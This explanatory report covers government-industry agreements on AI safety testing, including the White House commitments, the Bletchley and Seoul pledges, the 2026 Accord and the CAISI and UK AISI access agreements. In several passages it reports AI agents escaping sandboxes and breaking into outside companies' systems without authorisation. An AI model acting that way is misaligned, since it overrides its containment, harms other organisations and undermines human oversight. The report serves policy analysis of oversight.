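# Government-industry agreements on AI safety testing: what has been agreed, by whom, and whether it can be enforced

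## Who tests frontier AI models, and what kinds of agreement exist

In government-industry agreements on AI safety testing, AI companies promise governments that their most capable models will be tested for dangerous abilities. The first came in July 2023, when seven American companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. Since then, companies have joined further pledges at two international summits, and several have let government scientists test models before public release. Most of the promises are still voluntary, although the European Union and two American states have since passed laws on the subject.

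A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer a chemistry question or, with the right tools, work through a long task by itself, in which case it is called an agent. Each agreement defines "frontier" differently, and what counts as frontier changes as models improve.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with the American government's testing office on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even when models recognised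 a question as potentially dangerous, they answered it in most scenarios. The test therefore measured both the models' ability to answer and their willingness to do so, and a model can be worrying on one count but not the other.

Other evaluations simulate real attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated computer network belonging to a fictional company with commercial secrets, and had models try to break into it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded, one of them in just over five hours and without human help. The models ran without safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers often ask for a version with these reduced or removed, because refusals would hide the ability they want to measure. The network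 also had no human defenders, which makes it an easier target than many real ones, though the institute regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

### Why the timing of a test matters

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before a company releases a model. The developer can still respond to a bad result fairly easily at that stage by retraining the model, adding filters, restricting access or cancelling the launch. If testing happens after release, anyone who wants to misuse the model has had as much time with it as the testers. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer publishes the underlying files for anyone to download, later fixes don't reach existing copies. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. The American testing office has since assessed it, but Z.ai could not have recalled the copies whatever the assessment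 found.

Testing a model's hacking ability early also gives defenders time to repair weaknesses the model might exploit. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, rests partly on this idea. Participating companies give the government 30 days with a new model before it goes to "other trusted partners" such as operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Early testing under the order therefore means testing before the first outside partners receive the model, while under the agreements that the American testing office signed a month earlier, it means testing before the model is publicly available. A test done after those partners receive a model but before the public does would be early under the agreements and late under the order.

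Testing before release can't catch every problem, because users find new ways to apply a model once they have it. The American agreements of 2024 therefore gave the government access after release as well as before. The reporter David Sanger (2026) describes a harder problem that came up in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped the "sandboxes" that were supposed to contain them and hacked into other companies. Nearly all the cases came to light only afterwards. A model can do this before its developer releases it, so a check just before launch would come too late.

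### Why governments test when companies already do

AI companies run many evaluations of their own, and some hire outside firms to run more. The first reason to add government testers is that some evaluations may require classified knowledge that most company staff can't see, such as judging whether a model's advice on a weapon is correct or whether its attack code would work against a military network. In May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses the testing office, announced three new agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements address this need by allowing testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. Under Executive Order 14409, the benchmark itself is classified.

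The more familiar argument is independence, since a company testing its own model has its launch date and competitors in mind. Sanger points out that pharmaceutical companies don't approve their own drugs and that Boeing cannot certify its own planes. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* makes a similar comparison with cars, which federal researchers run into walls before publishing the data and setting national safety standards. That comparison is a bit generous to current AI testing, because the car regulator can impose standards, whereas Executive Order 14409, as the Congressional Research Service reads it, does not require licensing or clearance before release.

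Private evaluators are only partly independent, since the companies can limit their access or stop using them. Government testers aren't necessarily independent either. According to two former officials cited in the same Associated Press report, staff at the American office were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think the closer connection might bring the office more influence and funding.

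Governments can also compare models from different companies. Each developer chooses its own tests, so their published results may not be comparable. An outside body with access to several models can run the same test on all of them, and UK AISI plans to do this with models from companies other than OpenAI. Keeping the questions secret helps. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test and score higher than their general ability warrants.

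Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testing if the largest companies build their own evaluation systems and hire external evaluators. A good external evaluator could provide some independence, and one with several clients could also compare their models. Companies would find it much harder to get classified knowledge this way, so that knowledge is probably the strongest of these reasons for keeping testing inside government.

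### The testing bodies

The British government founded the **UK AI Security Institute (AISI)** in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It evaluates the most advanced models, often before launch, and Sanger calls it far larger and more powerful than its American counterpart. Its early access depends on the companies' consent and, to some extent, on Washington's. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with the institute, then dropped the request in October 2026.

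**CAISI.** The American office has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Sanger traces its origin to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes a statement in which the department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". In autumn 2026, around the time Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law permits, the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls it CAISI for simplicity, since the agreements it announced in May 2026 use that name.

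By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its current remit, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of American and foreign systems. It also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

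The **EU AI Office**, which the European Commission set up in 2024, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Its powers come from that law, so unlike the British and American bodies, it does not need a company's invitation.

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada each established or designated an institute in 2024. (Canada's also goes by CAISI.) At a summit in Seoul that May, ten countries and the EU agreed to link such bodies in an international network, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*.

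### Pledges, access agreements and laws

A collective pledge is a public statement of commitments that several companies make together, with or before governments. The companies are answerable to the governments present and, loosely, to the public. Anyone may complain if a company breaks the pledge, but the pledge itself gives nobody a remedy. When the White House announced such commitments in July 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the text called for some third-party oversight without detailing who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable. Fifteen companies had joined by the end of 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

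Governments sometimes take on part of the pledge themselves. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments and companies behind the statement on testing at the Bletchley Park summit, and a UK government (2023) press release from the same day adds that governments accepted a role in seeing that external testing takes place. In Seoul six months later, the promises came only from companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 of them committed to publishing safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and what it does if it finds them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more organisations joined later.

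The latest pledge is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary commitment by six companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the commitment as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", which is a fair description of all such pledges. Even the deadlines from a December meeting are partly aspirational. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) quotes a White House statement that each company "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January 2027.

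Under an access agreement, one company lets one government body test its models, and the two parties owe any duties in it to each other. If the company withheld a model, the testing body would naturally be the one to complain. A rival company or a member of the public would have no standing under the agreement. They might never learn of the breach, because the 2024 US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The parties can also change the terms between themselves. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

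A law differs from both because it applies to every company that meets its criteria, whether or not the company agrees. The company owes the duty to the state, and a regulator or public prosecutor can take action against a company that breaches it. The EU's AI Act is the main example, and California and New York also have state laws of this kind.

American executive orders are legally binding, but mostly on federal agencies. Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed agencies to build a testing process that companies may decline to join, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the resulting framework is also voluntary. Biden's 2023 order (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*) and the White House's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* also applied mainly to the government. A later president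 can cancel such an order at will, as Trump did with Biden's on his first day back in office.

The table lists the main instruments in date order. Laws are listed by the date they were signed, except the AI Act, which is listed by the date it entered into force.

| Date | Instrument | Parties | What is to be tested | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | US government; seven companies, later 16 | Companies' AI products, before release | Collective pledge |
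| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | US president and federal agencies | New models, before release | Executive order; rescinded January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley statement on safety testing | Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies | Next-generation models, for national security, safety and societal risks | Collective pledge |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 16 companies; others joined later | Each company's own models, under its safety framework | Collective pledge |
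| May 2024 | Seoul Statement of Intent | Ten countries and the EU | No specific models; cooperation on safety science | Political statement between governments |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | EU; providers of general-purpose models on its market | Models with systemic risk | Law |
| August 2024 | US agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | US AI Safety Institute and each company | Major new models, before and after release | Access agreements; later renegotiated |
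| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum on AI | US president and federal agencies | Frontier models, with developers' consent | Presidential memorandum |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission; companies that choose to sign | Signatories' models with systemic risk | Voluntary code linked to the AI Act |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | State of California; large frontier developers | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | State law |
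| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | State of New York; large frontier developers | Severe risks from frontier models | State law; takes effect January 2027 |
| May 2026 | CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | CAISI and each company | Models before and after public release | Access agreements |
| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | US president and federal agencies; companies by choice | Cyber capabilities, against a classified benchmark | Executive order; voluntary for companies |
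| August 2026 | Framework under Executive Order 14409 | US government; companies by choice | Hacking capabilities of advanced US models | Voluntary framework |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | US president; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (parent of xAI) | Models in training and in use, and the companies' controls over them | Collective pledge |
| December 2026 | Implementation dates for the Accord | White House and the same six companies | Model safety, with an external auditor in place by 31 December 2026 | Milestones under a collective pledge |

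## What companies and governments have promised together

Companies and governments have made four main collective pledges on testing: at the White House in July 2023, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and at the White House again in September 2026. None requires a company to hand an unreleased model to a government. British ministers came close to saying that the Bletchley pledge did, so its wording needs the closest reading.

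### The White House commitments of July 2023

The first seven companies to make voluntary AI commitments to the White House were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round that September. ExecutiveBiz's *8 Companies Commit to White House’s Responsible AI Development Efforts* lists the eight as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability.

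The text of July 2023, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In shortened form, the companies promise to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders
2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments
3. invest in security to protect unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model
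4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. develop watermarks or other ways to show that a piece of audio or video came from an AI system
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer

The first commitment covers most of the testing. The companies agree to red-team their systems, which means attacking them on purpose to find out how they fail, and to give "significant attention" to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools, including control of physical equipment; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination. The outside testers are "independent domain experts", and nothing in the text lets anyone but the company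 choose them. No government agency takes part in the testing. Governments are involved mainly through the second commitment, under which they may receive information.

Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models that are more powerful overall than the industry frontier, for which the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples. Models already on the market in July 2023 were therefore excluded. It's unclear whether the threshold is fixed at the 2023 frontier or rises with each new release. If it is fixed, the commitments now cover almost every flagship model, but if it rises, they don't require a company to red-team a new model that only equals a rival's. Some of the September signatories, such as Palantir and Salesforce, mainly sell business software, so the testing commitment may never have applied to any of their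 models.

The introduction gives companies a duty to make sure products are safe before releasing them to the public, including through external testing. The numbered commitment is looser because companies promise a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases" without a deadline for finishing the testing. Neither passage sets a minimum testing period or names a result that would stop a release.

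The introduction and the sixth commitment also differ on publication. In the introduction, companies make the results of their assessments public, whereas under the sixth commitment they publish their tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as they can do so responsibly. A company may have good reason to withhold the details of a bioweapons test, but the company also decides what is responsible.

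The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The text doesn't specify whose regulations count, so it's hard to tell whether the European and state laws passed since then have ended any part of the pledge. It also includes no penalties or complaints procedure. At the time, the White House called the commitments a first step toward binding obligations and said new laws and enforcement would have to follow. James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media told the Associated Press that many technology companies had a history of not keeping voluntary pledges.

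### The Bletchley statement of November 2023

The British government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments signed at the summit, is a general statement about the risks of frontier AI. The promises on testing are in a separate document from the second day, which the UK government published as a "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes". A chair's statement is the host's record of what a meeting concluded, not a contract or treaty that the participants sign.

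The statement lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It also lists the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It does not list China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration a day earlier, or any Chinese company.

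The statement's commitments depend mostly on its verbs. The table lists the main ones in order of appearance.

| Who | Wording | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and companies | "recognised the importance of" | Working together to test the next generation of models |
| All participants | "acknowledged" | That new models need rigorous risk assessment before and after deployment |
| Developers | "have responsibility to" | Devise and conduct safety testing |
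| Governments | "recognise their increasing role" | Seeing that outside evaluations of models developed in their countries take place |
| Governments | "plan, depending on their circumstances" | Investing in public testing capability |
| Governments | "will plan to" | Promoting consistent approaches and sharing results where it is safe to do so |
| United Kingdom | "has launched" | The AI Safety Institute |
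| All participants | "expressed the shared ambition" | Putting the session's outcomes into practice |

Of the actions in the table, only Britain's is complete. A government that "plans" to invest has only stated an intention, and "will plan to" collaborate is weaker still, because it only promises to form an intention later. Even for shared testing methods and standards, which would make one country's results usable in another, the governments say only that they will plan to work towards them "in due course".

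The statement commits companies to even less. Its strongest wording about them concerns their responsibility to devise and conduct their own safety tests. No clause obliges a company to hand over a model, give testers a minimum period with it, wait for their findings or act on them. A company could refuse a government's request for early access without breaching the statement's wording, though refusing would fit badly with the shared ambition to collaborate.

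The text also divides the work by country. Governments recognise a role in making sure that someone outside the company evaluates models "developed within their countries", under their own laws, and they will plan to share the results with the countries where the model will be deployed. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain's role would cover its models. The US government would have that role for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Britain would be among the countries waiting for the results. Each government also keeps its responsibility to protect its citizens from models deployed on its territory, which gives Britain some basis for testing American models itself but no way to obtain them before release.

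The official accounts were stronger, turning a recognition that collaboration matters into an agreement to collaborate. On the same day, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) announced that countries and companies had agreed a "ground-breaking plan". The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, called it "a historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models jointly before and after release. The release also quotes two company heads, neither of whom mentioned handing over a model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was excited to see the institute launch, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to "partnering closely" with it. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned in the same release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

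A week later, the government went further in a written statement by Paul Scully, the minister for technology and the digital economy. The House of Lords version, published as the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists among the summit's results a "joint agreement" that frontier models should be safety-tested before and after launch. According to Scully, companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models. He also welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance" to work with the new institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing". This last phrase refers to access to unreleased models, and the chair's statement contains nothing similar.

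Scully may have been right. Companies may have made such commitments at the meeting or in private, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) also reports that four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before deployment. But the statement gives no terms for that access, such as which models it covers, how early the institute would get them, or whether it would receive versions without safeguards. When Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided pre-release access, no one could point to a clause in the published statement that they had broken.

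### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government encouraged the leading companies to publish their safety policies. According to the UK Parliament statement, seven did: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, made publishing these policies a standing promise and extended it to more companies.

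The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 original signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai (China). The UK government added later signatories to the official page in February 2025.

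That day, political leaders separately issued *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) on behalf of the same ten countries and the EU that appear in the Bletchley testing statement. China's government was again absent, so Zhipu.ai made its promise without its own government joining the declaration.

The companies "undertake" to develop and deploy frontier models responsibly, and to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. They also affirm a list of "current best practices" that repeats the eight White House commitments of 2023 in the same order and in very similar words. Samsung, Zhipu.ai and others that had never joined the American pledge therefore agreed to much the same terms. The definition of frontier AI is broader than in 2023, covering general-purpose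 models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model no longer has to surpass its best rival to be included.

What is new in Seoul is the threshold, and the text builds it up in steps:

- The company sets out the level at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It explains how it chose that level and gives specific examples.
- It checks whether a model has reached the threshold and monitors how close it is getting.
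- It explains which safeguards and security measures will keep the risk below the threshold.
- If a model reaches the threshold anyway, the company follows a process it has written in advance, and continues only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the line.
- "In the extreme", if no mitigation can do that, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives an untrained person enough help to make a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model can give such help but filters reliably block it, the company may release the model with the filters on. If no filter works, the company has promised not to release it. This is the firmest promise in any of the four pledges, because it specifies an outcome that would stop a release.

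Each company still largely defines the promise for itself. It sets the threshold, tests the model and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. "Trusted actors", including the company's home government "as appropriate", should contribute to the thresholds, and a footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. But two companies could set very different thresholds for the same danger and both meet the commitments. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, raised this when he welcomed the commitments, arguing that thresholds need to be "interoperable" across companies and countries. A company can also change its approach later, as long as it tells the public and gives reasons.

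The duty to test before deployment is clearer than in the White House text of 2023. Companies commit to assessing risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The provision for external evaluation is much weaker. In the UK government text, risk assessments "should" consider results from external evaluators "as appropriate", such as independent third parties, the company's home government, and other bodies which that government deems appropriate. Companies are expected to consider any outside results they have, but they are not required to obtain them.

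A footnote defines the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. For an American developer, this means CAISI or another American agency. UK AISI has no special position, although a company may choose it as a third-party evaluator and the US government may approve it. The reported American request in 2026 that developers stop sharing unreleased models with UK AISI was unusual, but it didn't contradict the Seoul text.

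The last two commitments concern openness. Companies will publish how they carry out the pledge, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should share more detail privately with trusted actors such as their home government, again "as appropriate". They will also explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders could satisfy this clause by saying so. Sunak left out these qualifications when he claimed that the commitments "ensure" transparency and accountability from the leading companies.

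Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline or crossing a threshold. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The accord that President Trump posted on Truth Social on 29 September 2026 is much shorter, about a page plus signatures. According to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), the signatories besides Trump were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and representatives of Microsoft and Palantir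 also came to the meeting but did not sign.

Four companies have taken part in all four pledges. The table shows Bletchley participants as well as signatories. It counts only the 15 companies that joined the White House commitments in 2023 and the first 16 to join the Seoul commitments.

| Companies | White House 2023 | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
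| Amazon, Inflection AI, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere, IBM | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | Yes | No | No | No |
| G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | No | No | Yes | No |

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the central clauses at length. They describe four layers of control:

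1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment meaning, roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
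4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

**The Accord provides for auditors but not for government testing.** None of its four layers gives a public body access to a model. Government testing in the United States depends instead on the access agreements and on Executive Order 14409. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a change of direction from the June order, under which the government examines models before release, to the September accord, which relies on companies to police themselves.

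In this kind of audit, the auditor checks whether the company's controls work, for example by reviewing its records and procedures. The company is responsible for evaluations, which are part of the first layer and measure whether the model can break into a network or help design a weapon. A good auditor would probably run these tests too, but the Accord doesn't require it.

It does better on the timing of checks. The first layer applies "during training and deployment", without Seoul's "as appropriate", so a company can't leave its checks until just before launch. This clause and the one on hacking both respond to recent events. Mascellino connects the hacking clause with disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had reported models reaching beyond their test environments.

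It is a little unclear how firmly the companies have promised all this. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, points out that companies "should" implement the layers, which reads like advice. In a later, firmer sentence, the signatories declare that each company is "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. But MercoPress notes that the Accord sets no consequences for breaches, and the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that it puts no federal agency in charge of supervising compliance.

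The National Law Review also points out that the Accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, which methods to use or what to report. A company may hire and pay its own auditor and keep the findings private, in which case the public would have to take the company's word for the result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method either, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

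There is a reasonable case for leaving the details out. The National Law Review argues that detailed technical rules for AI would soon be out of date, whereas a requirement to have effective controls and independent checks could last longer. Banks and public companies already work under similar arrangements. That comparison supports this kind of requirement more than it supports the Accord, because the independence of a bank's auditor doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies can "define what counts as safety", which is hard to dispute given the Accord's text. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

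The clause on outside evaluators may matter more politically than its wording suggests. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best placed to review AI models, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on finding ways to do the most good, whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. The president has now endorsed outside review in principle, but the Accord doesn't settle whether those groups could carry it out.

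#### Embedded evaluators

The companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps or had promised to, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had gone further than the Accord. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that both men had also come to think AI development needs to slow down.

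*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the promised access as similar to an employee's. If the companies grant it, evaluators could watch a model during training and internal testing, and might notice problems that an auditor would only learn about from the company. This would be a stronger check than the Accord's third layer. But the promise comes from two companies acting individually, and the evaluators would again be private bodies rather than government staff.

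#### The December milestones

The Accord itself contains no deadlines for the four layers. The administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026 to set some, and CNA (2026) reports the results from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
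- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls, to which they "committed".
- Also by 31 January, each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The pledge is easier to check because it sets deadlines, such as 1 January for hiring an auditor. The order is a bit odd, though, because each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. And since those standards are "internal", the auditor may end up measuring each company against rules the company wrote itself.

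## Agreements that give a government access to an unreleased model

The collective pledges don't oblige a company to hand over a model, so government testers have had to arrange access with each company separately. CAISI has announced agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. UK AISI has arrangements with at least the first four. Most of the terms are secret, and the few texts that governments have published contain little about access to models.

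### The American agreements

CAISI's first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each one as a memorandum of understanding, which is a record of what two parties intend to do together. The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to get access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

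NIST hasn't published the memoranda. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, calls them non-legally binding, and governments normally use the term "memorandum" for agreements of that kind. The word "framework" leaves it unclear whether a company must provide every major model or only has a procedure for providing one when it chooses.

OpenAI's Sam Altman seemed to read the agreement broadly. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* quotes him welcoming "pre-release testing of our future models" and saying it was important for this to happen at the national level. That same week, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed, so he may also have been arguing against state rules.

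CAISI later renegotiated both agreements under the Trump administration. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* attributes the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and to America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. The agency doesn't list the changes, but it stated quite different priorities in its two announcements. In 2024, it expected the tests to cover "a range of risk areas" and linked them to President Biden's executive order and the voluntary commitments of 2023. In May 2026, it emphasised national security and a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". CAISI can therefore test an American model partly to judge how far ahead American companies are. But the terms may have changed less than the announcements, because press releases tend to follow the politics of the day.

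On 5 May 2026, NIST announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It calls them "agreements" and doesn't specify their legal form.

CAISI has signed a more formal contract with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for secure computing between organisations. NIST announced the contract, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. American law lets federal laboratories use CRADAs to share staff, equipment and research results with outside partners, and it protects trade secrets that a partner provides. A CRADA would suit model testing fairly well, but NIST hasn't disclosed whether any AI developer has signed one for that purpose.

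CAISI's total of more than 40 completed evaluations may include several of the same model. It also appears to combine evaluations done before and after release, so the number of models CAISI tested before release could be far lower. NIST does not name the models that remain unreleased or their developers.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's agreement to work with NIST on adversarial assessments, which look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model. They will also develop shared datasets and procedures so that other testers can reproduce the results. Microsoft mentions tests of its frontier models, but not which models CAISI will receive or when. Its account might suggest a research partnership, whereas NIST puts pre-deployment evaluation first. Both descriptions could be accurate, but only the text of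 the agreement would show how much Microsoft has promised to hand over.

### From signature to hand-over

The phrase "major new models" in the 2024 announcement is the closest public definition of what an American agreement covers. NIST gives no threshold for "major", such as an amount of training compute or a test score. A new flagship model would surely count. It is less clear whether a company must provide a smaller model, an update to an existing one, or a model that only its own staff will use. The question about internal models is especially important because of the sandbox escapes of 2026.

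The public descriptions are equally vague about timing. Testing happens before a model is publicly available, but neither NIST announcement gives a minimum number of days, whereas Executive Order 14409 has a 30-day period. A company could give testers a month with a model or only a few days, and both would count as access before release. A short period may be enough for automated questions, but it is much less useful for experts who want to try an attack, study why it failed and try again.

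#### What the testers receive

In the simplest form of access, the model stays on the company's servers, and testers send it requests and read the answers, much as a paying customer would. This is easy to arrange and keeps the model's weights safe, but the company's filters may block the requests testers want to study, and the company may be able to see what they ask.

To deal with the first problem, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. This wording implies that in some cases developers provide only the protected version.

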